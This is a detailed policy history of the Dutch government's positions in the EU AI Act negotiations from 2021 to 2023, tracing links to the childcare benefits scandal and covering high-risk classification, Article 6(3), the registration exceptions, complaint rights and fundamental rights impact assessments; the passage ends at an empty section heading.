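# The Dutch position in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2023

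## The negotiations, the childcare benefits scandal and who spoke for the Netherlands

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, on 21 April 2021. The member states' governments negotiated it in the Council, the EU institution where they vote on laws, and reached agreement with the European Parliament in December 2023. The Netherlands took part under two cabinets led by the liberal prime minister Mark Rutte. Three months before the proposal appeared, Rutte's third cabinet had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm. The documents support reading some of what Dutch ministers then asked for in Brussels as a lesson from that scandal, but not all of it.

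### The Act and its timetable

The Act regulates AI systems much as the EU already regulates machines or toys, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Dutch ministers explained the four risk levels to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, in its *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a record of written questions and answers. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, including social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public, for instance by facial recognition. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and the maker or an outside body must confirm this in a conformity assessment before the system is sold or used. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III,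 which covers eight areas ranging from recruitment to policing and public benefits. At the third level, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, people must know that they are dealing with AI. For all other systems there are voluntary codes of conduct.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, rather than on the user. The word "user" is slightly misleading, as Vermeer (2023), the official who coordinated the Dutch position, pointed out in a set of slides, *Artificial Intelligence*. It means the organisation that uses the system, not the person affected by the result. If a tax office builds its own risk model to score parents' applications, it is both provider and user, and the parents are neither.

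The proposal first went to a Council working party, where national experts discussed it article by article. Vermeer counted 37 discussions and seven written rounds in the Council between May 2021 and November 2022. On 6 December 2022 the ministers adopted a general approach, the agreed text that is the Council's mandate for talks with the European Parliament. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en de Staatssecretaris* (Adriaansens and Van Huffelen, 2022), a report of the meeting to the Dutch parliament, records that the vote was unanimous. The rules required only a qualified majority, so the Netherlands never had a veto and needed allies for whatever it wanted.

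The European Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, and the Council, Parliament and Commission began their final negotiation, the trilogue. The governments were still negotiating among themselves on 1 December, when their ambassadors approved a revised mandate for the Spanish presidency of the Council, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. The last round of the trilogue began on 6 December and ended in a provisional deal on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Council's final approval to 21 May 2024 and the Act's entry into force to 1 August 2024. The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and in June 2026 the Council approved postponing them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

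### The benefits scandal and SyRI

Dutch parents can claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. Between about 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters and reclaimed the benefit in full, often tens of thousands of euros. Alexandra van Huffelen, who had to help repair the damage as state secretary for benefits, put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 25,000. In a speech to a European audience, she described weekly meetings with victims who had lost jobs, homes and marriages, some of whom had also had their children taken into care (Van Huffelen, 2022, *Toespraak Alexandra van Huffelen, 30 maart 2022, Brussel*).

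From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-classification model, a self-learning algorithm that scored applications for the likelihood of error or fraud. Staff then examined the files with the highest scores. One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two otherwise identical applications could get different scores. The tax authority also kept data about Dutch citizens' second nationality that it had no reason to keep. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found these practices unlawful. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* quoted the verdict that the tax authority had processed dual-nationality data in a "discriminatory and therefore improper manner".

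Van Huffelen named four failings in the scandal: the risk assessment included discriminatory assumptions, the algorithm itself was biased against women and people with an immigration background, no human verified the outcome, and nobody, including the highest court, listened to the people who protested. Officials did handle the flagged files, but the model gave them no reasons for a high score, which left them little to verify. She called AI an amplifier, "part of the problem, but not the heart of the problem". The timeline supports her view, since the false accusations began years before the model was introduced. A harsh benefits law and the courts that upheld it did much of the harm without any software.

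In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It too spread the blame widely, among ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Pieter Omtzigt, the member of parliament who had done much to uncover the affair, told Politico that there had been "a total lack of checks and balances", and doubted that the country had done enough to prevent another scandal.

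By then the state had lost a court case over another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked data from different public bodies to identify people with a heightened risk of benefit or tax fraud. Civil-society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life because it was too opaque for anyone to check how the system reached its results. Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, count the ruling among the leading cases. They explain that it came from a civil court because individuals can contest single decisions before an administrative court, but a public body's choice to use an algorithm is not a "decision" under Dutch administrative law.

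Systems like these were common. In a 2018 survey that Verboeket and Van den Brink cite, 48% of the public bodies that responded used algorithms, mostly to flag a raised risk of fraud, early school leaving or subsiding foundations, for example. The Commission's proposed rules for high-risk AI in the public sector therefore concerned things that Dutch authorities did every day.

### Who made the Dutch position

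Three ministries were jointly responsible for the file: economic affairs, justice and the interior. The minister of economic affairs negotiated in the Telecom Council, the meeting of ministers that dealt with the Act. The interior ministry was responsible for digitalisation, and Van Huffelen became state secretary there in January 2022 (in English she used the title of minister). The justice ministry was responsible for the police. This division was visible on 30 November 2022, when members of parliament pressed the economic affairs minister, Micky Adriaansens, about police exceptions to the duty to register high-risk systems. She asked her colleague at justice to answer, who replied the next day in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2022). Agreement among the three ministries evidently took work, as Vermeer's timeline lists weekly interdepartmental sessions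 in the spring of 2022 just to settle positions.

For much of the negotiation these ministers were caretakers. Rutte's third cabinet stayed on after its resignation until 10 January 2022, so an outgoing government wrote the first Dutch assessment of the Act. An outgoing minister, Stef Blok, attended the ministers' discussion of 14 October 2021 and reported on it to parliament (Blok, 2021, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). Rutte's fourth cabinet fell in July 2023, about three weeks into the trilogue, and was a caretaker when the deal was struck. That month the Data Protection Authority, in its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands July 2023* (2023), called for decisive political choices on algorithms, even from an outgoing government. There is little sign that caretaker status changed the Dutch position on the Act. However, only the fourth cabinet worked on the Act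 with full authority, for about eighteen months, and the general approach dates from that period.

Parliament followed the negotiations closely. In March 2022 the committee for digital affairs asked, through its clerk, for a calendar of decisions in Brussels and for any change in the cabinet's position (Boeve, 2022, *Verzoek om informatie t.b.v. stand van zaken Verordening Kunstmatige Intelligentie (AI)*). Minister Adriaansens replied in May (*Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2022). Members tried to steer the cabinet mainly through motions, which ask the government to act but do not legally bind it. Renske Leijten and Queeny Rajkowski wanted room for national supervision of algorithms, and Stephan van Baarle asked for concrete anti-discrimination provisions in EU regulations. Another motion called for a compulsory human rights assessment before public bodies use algorithms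 to judge people. The cabinet did not support every motion. It advised the house to reject one that called for registering every high-risk government system, without exceptions. An internal note from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beslisnota kamerbrief uitzondering registratieplicht rechtshandhaving in AI Verordening* (2022), concerns that motion.

No statement by Rutte himself on the Act has come to light, and the statements on record are from his ministers. The closest thing to a statement from him is the European Council's conclusions of October 2020, which invited the Commission to provide a clear and objective definition of high-risk AI systems. Rutte sat on the European Council as head of government, but nothing in the conclusions can be traced to him personally.

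The ministers' record consists of several kinds of document, some more candid than others. The first is the BNC fiche, the standard assessment that the cabinet sends to parliament after a Commission proposal. The one on the AI Act went out on 31 May 2021 with a cover letter from the foreign minister, Sigrid Kaag. The cabinet also sends parliament written answers to its questions, an annotated agenda before each meeting of ministers and a report afterwards. Because parliament holds the cabinet to account, the cabinet has a reason to present its results favourably in all of these. Adriaansens (2022) was assessing her own results when she told parliament in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, the agenda of 23 November, that most of the Dutch aims had reached the Council text. The written comments that the Netherlands sent to the other governments during the seven rounds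 are a useful check, because they contain its requests as proposed wording, including those that failed.

The *Documents* page of the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the European Union lists no Dutch non-paper on the AI Act from 2021 to 2023. A non-paper is an informal position paper that a government circulates without being formally bound by it. The page does list Dutch non-papers on the Data Act, the Digital Markets Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The closest items are a position paper on AI legislation from January 2020 and a non-paper on innovative and trustworthy AI from October 2020. The Dutch seem to have worked on the AI Act through the ordinary channels of the Council.

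### How far the scandal explains the Dutch line

The best evidence for a causal link is a speech of 30 March 2022 in which Van Huffelen, the cabinet member responsible for digital policy, gave the scandal as her reason for wanting changes to the AI Act. She welcomed the Commission's proposals and said that they could be improved, "especially with the Dutch childcare benefits case in mind". After listing the four failings, she drew four demands from them: that all high-risk systems be certified before use; that impact assessments cover fundamental rights over a system's whole life; that people affected get clear information, above all about government systems, and a legal right to complain; and that a human be involved in important decisions.

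The speech was one minister's, and she described her wish to certify all AI systems, not only high-risk ones, as a personal view. She also left open whether the right to complain belonged in the AI Act or elsewhere. But her themes reappeared in the cabinet's official line. In November 2022 Adriaansens listed the changes made at Dutch request, including a right to complain, attention to fundamental rights in the risk analysis of high-risk systems, and a duty for public bodies to register their use of such systems in an EU database. She also drew parliament's attention to one entry on the high-risk list, systems that check whether people are entitled to benefits, which had an obvious connection to the childcare benefits scandal.

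Press coverage tends to link the scandal to Dutch policy more directly than the politicians it quotes do. Euractiv's *Once bitten, Netherlands wants to move early on algorithm supervision* presented Dutch policy in late 2022 as a reaction to the scandal, and credited pressure from countries like the Netherlands for the wider duty to register. Van Huffelen's quoted remarks are about explainable systems, human rights and trust and do not mention the scandal, so the causal explanation is the journalist's. In DutchNews' *'Dangerous' algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023), Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Data Protection Authority, called the scandal a case in point, but he was discussing supervision at home, not the Dutch position in the Council.

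The cabinet that wrote the May 2021 fiche had resigned over the benefits scandal four and a half months earlier, yet the Dutch government's *Fiche 2* mentions neither the scandal nor SyRI. It comes closest in a remark that experience with AI had shown a need for new rules, and in a passage on the constitution which warns that biased systems can lead to discrimination and affect the right to social security. The omission may mean little, since a fiche follows a fixed template with little room for national history. The cabinet's emphasis is more telling, and reads like that of a government that expected to be regulated. It complained that the definition of AI was so wide that it might cover every algorithmic information system, and it worried about the costs and extra work for public bodies. It noted that the proposal gave citizens no new rights, accepted that the Act was not meant to do so,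 and asked for such rights in other legislation. Eighteen months later, the cabinet was counting a right to complain, in the Act itself, as a Dutch success.

Other parts of the position are older than the cabinet's fall. The cabinet responded to the Commission's first plans in April 2020 with its *Government assessment of White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. It already backed a risk-based approach, wanted easy access to complaint procedures, and asked for national security and law enforcement to be treated separately. The scandal had been public since 2018 and the SyRI ruling was two months old, so they may have had some influence, but they can hardly explain the request on national security.

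Domestic politics could also have shaped the Dutch position independently of Van Huffelen. Before the March 2021 election, campaigners persuaded nine parties to sign a pact for algorithm supervision and compulsory human rights assessments. Bits of Freedom, the digital rights group behind the pact, reported in *The secret services' reign of confusion, rogue mayors, racist tech* (2023) that both points ended up in the fourth cabinet's coalition agreement. That cabinet's ministers would therefore have had reason to push for such safeguards whoever held the digital portfolio. The scandal dominated Dutch politics that winter and probably helped the campaigners, but this is an inference. The documents firmly support only the narrower claim that the scandal gave the minister for digitalisation her stated reasons for demanding stronger rights for people whom government systems judge, and that several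 of those demands were Dutch policy in the Council by the end of 2022.

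## Which government algorithms should count as high-risk

Much of the protection Van Huffelen wanted for people assessed by government systems depends on the Act treating those systems as high-risk. A benefits algorithm falls into that category only if it meets the Act's definition of AI and its use is classed as high-risk. In 2021 the Dutch cabinet worried that these conditions would cover too many systems. But by October 2022 it was asking the other governments to delete a test that would have exempted some systems on the high-risk list.

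### The definition of AI

The Commission's definition of AI covered software that was built with a method listed in Annex I and could produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals set by people. The list went well beyond machine learning, to classical statistics, decision trees and search methods. Under this definition, a municipality that used a simple regression to estimate which welfare files contained errors was using AI. In its fiche of May 2021, the Dutch government complained that the definition included many existing systems that are not normally called AI, although it understood why the Commission did not want to cover only self-learning systems.

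By October ministers were more relaxed about the definition of AI. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published that autumn, they pointed out that science has no fixed definition either, and accepted that the deciding factor should be an algorithm's possible risk to people, not its technical sophistication. This was sensible so soon after the benefits scandal, since a crude risk score can do as much damage as a sophisticated one. Ministers were still looking for ways to make the definition more precise.

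The same cabinet sounded more concerned in Brussels. Seventeen governments submitted written comments that autumn, which the secretariat of the Council of the EU compiled in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table dated 18 November. The Netherlands warned of an "overbroad scope of application". It worried that a wide definition, a long list of techniques and loosely worded high-risk areas might together burden systems that posed hardly any risk.

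Many others agreed, some more bluntly. Austria thought the definition would turn almost any modern software into AI, and Estonia wanted to keep only the more complicated kinds of machine learning. Denmark proposed wording that required "a level of autonomy", with a recital to exclude software that only follows codified rules. The Dutch asked for a scope limited to systems whose characteristics justify the extra rules, which mostly restates the problem. They proposed no replacement text, explaining that they could offer only general comments at that stage.

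In May 2022 Adriaansens told parliament that the cabinet could accept a broad definition of AI combined with a sharp boundary around high-risk AI. Most AI applications would fall into the lowest category and face no requirements, so a broad definition would add little burden as long as the high-risk category was tightly drawn. Six months later, Adriaansens judged that the definition in the Council's text covered a broad enough range of applications.

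The Dutch view of the AI definition shifted from too broad to broad enough, but the definition had also narrowed. The Council's general approach dropped the statistical and search methods and required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy". Under the final Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output, and a recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A hand-made checklist of fraud indicators is therefore probably outside the Act, even if its indicators are unfair.

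### Why public bodies were exposed

The fiche noted that most of the uses in Annex III are public, with finance and recruitment as the main exceptions. An authority that builds its own system can have a provider's duties as well as a user's, but the cabinet found it unclear when that happens. By October 2021 the Commission had explained more in workshops, but ministers told parliament that practice was often messier than the definitions, for instance when companies and authorities develop a system together. In its comments to the Council, the Netherlands asked for clearer roles for government organisations that build and use AI in-house.

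In the same comments, the Netherlands also asked for a broader entry on education. The Commission's wording referred to "students", which could be read as leaving out primary and secondary schools, where the children are younger and more vulnerable. The Dutch proposed to cover institutions "at all levels" and to include systems that steer the learning process as well as those that grade its results. The final Annex III uses almost the same words, but other governments may have asked for this too, so it is uncertain whether the Dutch request led to the change. In October 2022 the Dutch also asked for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation to be added to the high-risk list.

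The cabinet changed its mind about who should be able to amend the list. In May 2021 it accepted that the Commission could do so by delegated act, provided only that the power lasted for a fixed, renewable period. Under that procedure the Commission decides and the Council or Parliament can only object. In the autumn the cabinet called Annexes I and III "essential elements" of the law and asked for implementing acts instead, which normally go through a committee of member states. This request conflicted with the cabinet's own statement in the fiche that only a delegated act can change a regulation's annexes. The final Act keeps delegated acts for Annex III and grants the power for five years at a time, with tacit renewal, much as the cabinet had requested in the fiche.

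### Costs, small firms and sandboxes

The Commission estimated that making one high-risk system comply would cost about €10,000, compared with an average development cost of €170,000. Users would pay another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Neither figure included audits. A member state would need 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, depending on what its existing authorities could already do.

The cabinet thought these estimates were all too low. They left out the cost of delay while a system waits for its conformity assessment or an outside check. Public bodies would soon face extra costs because so many of their uses were on the list, and it was still unclear how many systems the definition would cover. The cabinet's "cautious" view was that 25 supervisors would not be enough either, but it gave no figures of its own in the fiche.

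Members of the liberal VVD, Rutte's party, raised concerns about compliance costs for small companies. Ministers replied that compliance had to remain affordable but that they still had to study the costs. They also cited a Commission consultation in which more than three quarters of the companies had not named compliance costs as a potential problem. They promised a test with small businesses and said they would use the results in the negotiations.

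The panel met on 22 September 2022, almost a year later. The participants were employees of small firms, consultants who also built AI systems, and investors in start-ups. According to the report that Adriaansens sent to parliament, officials had planned to ask whether the duties were clear and what support would help, but their opening presentation prompted so many questions that they never got to ask. Participants confused AI systems in general with high-risk ones, although only high-risk systems carry heavy duties. One question was whether a laboratory that analyses anonymous biological samples to give dietary advice would be running a high-risk system. Officials could not yet answer some questions because the governments had not discussed the relevant articles.

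The exercise failed as a measurement of costs, but it produced one useful finding, that the main burden for small firms as a whole would be working out their role under the Act and their product's category. Twelve days later the Dutch objected in the Council to a new test that would have made this classification harder. There is no evidence that the panel prompted the objection, though its finding would have supported it.

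The Dutch had more success with regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where developers can test a system under a supervisor's guidance before putting it on the market. Small firms get priority, and should need less paid legal advice because the supervisor helps them. Ministers told parliament that a sandbox does not suspend the Act's requirements. In 2021 the cabinet wanted clear criteria for admission. In November 2022 Adriaansens reported that the Council had, at Dutch request, made it easier for companies, supervisors and lawmakers to learn from the sandboxes. The Council had earlier added information services and awareness campaigns for small firms, after requests from several governments, including the Dutch.

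### The dispute over Article 6(3)

Under the 2021 proposal, a system was high-risk if Annex III listed its intended purpose, regardless of how much weight anyone gave to its output. In May 2022 Adriaansens reported doubts among the governments about this approach. Classifying systems by intended use alone might also catch some that were unlikely to violate anyone's rights. For example, a tool might check whether a claimant has filled in every box on a benefits form, which is part of assessing entitlement but does not decide it.

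The Czech government, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2022, tried to solve this with an extra test in Article 6(3). The Dutch reply, circulated on 4 October as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), reproduces the Czech text. A listed system would be high-risk if its output took effect immediately, without a human needing to validate it, or if its output was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision and might therefore lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Dutch acknowledged the aim of capturing only the systems that really bring a high risk.

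The Dutch nevertheless asked for the whole paragraph to be deleted. The extra layer depended on how people use a system, but the provider has to classify it beforehand and cannot always know what a user will do with it. Suppose a company sells the same scoring software to two cities. Caseworkers in the first city read every file and glance at the score, while those in the second open only the files with the highest scores. The software is arguably accessory in the first city and decisive in the second, but the company must classify it before either city has installed it. The Dutch also considered the layer unnecessary because Annex III already limits the high-risk category to particular purposes.

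The Czechs could have answered that the provider defines the intended purpose and writes the instructions, so it could prescribe how much weight the output should have. But instructions do not determine how much a caseworker with a hundred files will rely on the score. A better reply is that the Dutch argument hardly works for an authority that builds its own model, as the tax authority did in the benefits scandal, because such an authority knows its own procedures. It would, however, be judging for itself whether the strict rules apply, and would have every reason to classify its own software as accessory.

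The Netherlands lost this argument in the Council. The general approach kept the extra layer but reversed it, so that a listed system was high-risk unless its output was purely accessory and therefore unlikely to cause a significant risk. From the Dutch point of view this was an improvement, because whoever claimed the exception had to justify it. Adriaansens did not mention the failed request when she told parliament that most of the Dutch aims were in the text.

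### A fraud score under four texts

A model trained on old cases could give each benefit claimant a fraud-risk score. A caseworker would then examine the claimants with high scores and decide whether to stop or reclaim the benefit.

This system is high-risk under the 2021 proposal, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This applies even if the score only selects files for inspection, since the inspection serves to establish whether the claimant is entitled to the money. The caseworker's review does not change the classification.

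Under the Czech text, the human review could determine whether the system counts as high-risk. The score has no immediate effect, because a human validates the result, so the first case does not apply. The classification then depends on whether the score is purely accessory. The authority would say that it is, since the caseworker makes the decision. A claimant could reply that nobody would have opened the file without the high score. The claimant has the better argument, given what happened to Dutch parents, but a provider who wanted to avoid the strict rules would have had an arguable case.

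The Dutch amendment would have deleted paragraph 3. The score's listed purpose alone would then have made it high-risk, as in 2021.

The final Act reaches the same result in a different way. It kept a filter in Article 6(3), under which a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. This covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare an assessment. An authority might well call a fraud score preparatory, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, defined as in EU data protection law, is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as their reliability or behaviour. A score that predicts whether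 a named claimant is likely to commit fraud fits that definition, so the system is high-risk even when a caseworker is involved.

For the kind of algorithm that mattered most in the Netherlands, the outcome is as strict as the Dutch had asked, but they did not get the general rule they wanted. The form-checking tool can avoid the high-risk classification, and its provider decides whether it qualifies, although the provider must document that assessment. The earlier objection that a provider cannot foresee how others will use a system still applies to the exceptions.

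### Social scoring and recommender algorithms

The cabinet was slower to take a position on private companies. The Commission wanted to ban social scoring by or on behalf of public authorities, meaning the rating of people by their behaviour or characteristics with harmful consequences for them. In 2021 members of the liberal-democratic party D66 asked whether the ban should also cover private actors, and ministers answered that they were still considering it. Ministers were also undecided about the ban's many qualifications. They argued that a prohibition has to be precise, but that one that is too narrow may fail to prevent the discrimination and exclusion it targets.

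Adriaansens did not return to the question in her letters to parliament of May and November 2022. The Council extended the ban to private actors in its general approach, and the final Act applies it to everyone. The Netherlands may have contributed to this change, but the cabinet did not claim in those letters that it had.

The cabinet took a position on recommender algorithms, which select what people see on social media, because the Dutch parliament asked it to. In 2021 it had pointed to another EU law, the Digital Services Act, as the place to deal with the largest platforms. Queeny Rajkowski and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz then carried a motion calling for curbs on disruptive recommender algorithms. The European Parliament meanwhile proposed listing such systems as high-risk. In October 2023 ministers informed the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands had told the Council presidency it wanted to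 support this proposal in the trilogue. They also said they were watching whether the European Parliament's other additions to the high-risk list were proportionate, so their general position had hardly changed. The final Annex III contains no entry for recommender algorithms, and the Digital Services Act remains the main law for those used by the largest platforms.

### Clarifying the rules instead of delaying them

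Uncertainty about what counts as high-risk returned once the Act was in force. In October 2025, a later Dutch cabinet circulated a paper on EU digital law among the other governments. In *EU digital laws overhaul must prioritize legal clarity, Dutch government warns*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the paper called for simpler implementation of the AI Act rather than extended deadlines. The Dutch government's *Non-paper on reducing the regulatory burden of the digital rulebook* welcomed reducing unnecessary burdens on public as well as private bodies, as long as the rules kept their objectives. The government was already worried about burdens in 2021, but it no longer treated more time as the remedy.

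The Commission still proposed a delay. In December 2025 the cabinet rejected further postponement because it would create more uncertainty for businesses, according to PONT Data & Privacy's *Kabinet steunt digitale omnibus maar trapt op de rem* (2025). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after a decision that enough support was available, with a final date in case no decision came. The cabinet's fallback was fixed dates, a Dutch preference described in PPC Land's *Netherlands raises serious concerns about EU Digital Omnibus privacy changes*. Later the Ministerie van Economische Zaken asked the Dutch Senate to lift its reservation so that the cabinet could support the compromise in the Council.

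The EU adopted the delay on 8 July 2026, with the fixed dates set out in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The rules for a benefits agency's fraud score now start in December 2027, sixteen months later than in the original Act.

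## Transparency, complaints and protection against discrimination

Classifying a fraud score as high-risk puts duties on its provider and user, but does not by itself ensure that claimants know the score exists or can contest it. In 2021 the cabinet accepted this as normal for a product law and left citizens' rights to other legislation. By the end of 2023 the Act contained a right to complain, a right to an explanation and a duty to tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them. The Netherlands deserves some credit for these additions, but probably less than its ministers implied in their letters.

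### The remedies people already had

In September 2021 members of the green party GroenLinks asked the cabinet to press for anyone subjected to an AI system to have the right to transparency, to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, and to contest them. The Christian Democrats raised the lack of such rights for consumers. In answers the Tweede Kamer published, ministers explained that the Act dealt with developers and users, while consumer, administrative and data-protection law governed how those organisations treat the public. People could go to a supervisory authority or a court under those laws. Public bodies already had to give reasons for their decisions, and the government's own guidelines ruled out algorithms whose results nobody can trace or check. Ministers considered one point unresolved, how the Act's new duties would count in a case under existing law, and promised to ask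 the Commission about it.

This described the law accurately. A benefits claimant can object to a decision, appeal to an administrative court and ask an authority what data it holds. The SyRI ruling had also shown that a court could strike down an opaque system without an AI Act.

But the parents in the benefits scandal had most of these remedies too, and for years they did not work. The highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of the law until 2019, and the Data Protection Authority published its finding on nationality data only in 2020. A parent who did not know that a score had selected the file would also have had no reason to ask about it. Data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but the tax authority could have argued that officials handled the flagged files. On 7 December 2023, two days before the deal on the Act, the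 EU's Court of Justice limited this defence in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that a score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily.

### Registration and its exceptions

Three of the changes that Adriaansens credited to Dutch requests in November 2022 relate to this gap. One was the duty for public bodies to register their use of high-risk systems. Under the 2021 proposal, only providers had to register. If a company sold a scoring system to forty municipalities, the EU database would show the company and the product, but none of the municipalities. The general approach required public bodies to register themselves and select the system they planned to use. They could not use a system that its provider had not registered. Article 49 of the final Act keeps the duty to register.

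The draft of autumn 2022 exempted police, border, migration and asylum authorities from registering in the database. Belgium supported the exemption in comments that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 October, but pointed out that it covered these authorities only as users. Belgium wanted to exempt them as providers too, because many of them build or configure their own tools. The general approach excluded listed systems in these fields from the provider's duty to register. Under that text, a police force could have built a risk model and used it without any entry in the database.

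Adriaansens did not mention the exception when she presented the registration duty to parliament on 23 November. Members noticed it, and the cabinet advised them to reject the motion for registration without exceptions. The cabinet's general view dated from 2021, when ministers accepted that law enforcement could justify different rules on informing the people concerned. They also held that the police should be as open as possible and able to account for their systems, for instance in a criminal trial.

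A public entry might show suspects which methods to avoid. This is a reasonable argument for not publishing the entry, but a supervisor could still see it. The final Act puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section of the database, which only the Commission and the responsible national authorities can read. The members who wanted registration without exceptions therefore got most of the registration they had asked for, but these entries are not public.

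Civil-society organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, wanted public bodies to register every AI system they use, whatever its risk level. A register of only high-risk systems depends on providers classifying their own products correctly, and outsiders cannot check what is missing from it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, partly met this demand. Providers must also register systems on the Annex III list that they conclude are not high-risk, but the database does not cover public bodies' other systems.

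How much the Netherlands contributed to the registration duty is hard to establish. Van Huffelen had called for clear information about government systems in March 2022, and Euractiv credited countries like the Netherlands with pushing for the wider duty. In February 2022, the Council of the EU compiled comments on this half of the Act from 21 governments, including the Netherlands. Belgium's comments attribute proposals on sandboxes to the Netherlands by name, but not the registration duty. This evidence supports what Adriaansens told parliament about sandboxes. Her claim about registration is plausible, but other governments may have asked for the same thing.

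Members of parliament also had trouble checking such claims. In 2023 the far-right PVV complained that reports from Brussels repeatedly mentioned that the Netherlands had "drawn attention" to some point, without estimating the effect. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2023) replied in *Brief Schriftelijk Overleg beantwoording verslag Telecomraad 2 juni 2023* that other governments' positions could be confidential, and that it was not always immediately clear whether anyone had been persuaded.

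### The right to complain and the right to an explanation

The Commission's proposal contained no complaints procedure. Under both the general approach and Article 85 of the final Act, people and organisations that suspect an infringement of the Act can complain to the supervisor. Groups like those that sued over SyRI can therefore complain without first finding a victim. The right is still weak, because the supervisor takes complaints into account in its work but cannot restore a benefit that another authority has stopped. The European Parliament also wanted the Act to let people challenge the supervisor in court, but the negotiators dropped this in the trilogue.

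The dates support the Dutch claim here. In October 2021 the cabinet accepted that the Act would give citizens no new rights. In March 2022 Van Huffelen asked for a legal right to complain, and by November 2022 the Council's text included one. She had not specified which law should contain it, so the dates do not prove that the Dutch were responsible for the provision, but no other demand in her speech matches the Council's text so closely.

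The right to an explanation came from the European Parliament, and Adriaansens never claimed credit for it. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on the output of a listed high-risk system. The person affected can then ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. GroenLinks had requested something close to this in 2021. The right might not help every claimant, since an authority could argue that its caseworker based the decision on the file and not on the score that led to the file.

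The duty to notify is more useful to someone in the parents' position. In October 2023 Adriaansens and Van Huffelen listed "a duty to notify citizens" first among the points they were watching in the trilogue. Article 26 of the final Act requires users of listed systems to tell people when those systems make or assist decisions about them, with separate rules for law enforcement. The cabinet had moved some way from its answers of 2021, when it thought such rights belonged in existing law.

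### Who examines the risk to people's rights

The third change Adriaansens reported concerned the provider's risk analysis. The Commission had asked for an analysis of "known and foreseeable risks" without specifying what was at risk. The general approach specified risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as does Article 9 of the final Act. This was a modest gain, because protecting fundamental rights was already one of the law's aims. Adriaansens presented the change as making the duty explicit.

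A provider can test whether a model makes more mistakes about women than about men, but it may not know that a city will run the model in only two neighbourhoods, or that families will lose their payments while an inquiry is under way. The user makes those choices, so the user should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

In 2021, GroenLinks asked whether users should also undergo a conformity assessment, since people can misuse a well-designed system. Ministers answered that providers must warn of foreseeable misuse and that users must follow the instructions. Existing obligations, such as the data protection impact assessment, would continue to apply.

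The Dutch government had its own tool for assessing how algorithms affect human rights, the IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes), which researchers at Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry. Officials use it to discuss why they want an algorithm, what data and model it needs, how they will act on its output and which rights it affects. Kauthar Bouchallikh and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed a motion to make the IAMA compulsory before anyone uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them.

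In November 2022 Adriaansens replied that such an obligation had to be considered together with the new duties in the AI Act, and referred to the stronger risk analysis. This hardly answered the motion, because the members had asked about organisations that use algorithms, and she pointed to a duty on those that make them. An authority that builds its own model is both maker and user, but a municipality that buys one is only a user.

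The European Parliament proposed an assessment by users. According to Agence Europe's *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*, the Council was open to the idea in July 2023, subject to adjustments, and the Spanish presidency was sounding out the governments. Van Huffelen had wanted impact assessments to cover fundamental rights over a system's whole life, so the Dutch were probably sympathetic. But she and Adriaansens did not mention this assessment when they listed their priorities in October.

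Article 27 of the final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, from private organisations that provide public services, and from users of systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect and harm, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if things go wrong. They must then notify the supervisor of the results. This duty is binding but narrower than the one proposed in the motion, because it covers only high-risk systems and not every algorithm that evaluates people.

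The Rathenau Institute, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, argued in 2021 that developers should also have to show that a high-risk system is effective. Blok, Grapperhaus and colleagues (2021), in *Reactie op Rathenau Instituut*, called this a good point and promised to consider it. Article 27 does not include this requirement, so an authority can complete the assessment under that article without evidence that its fraud model finds more fraud than a random sample would.

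### National rules and the motions on supervision and discrimination

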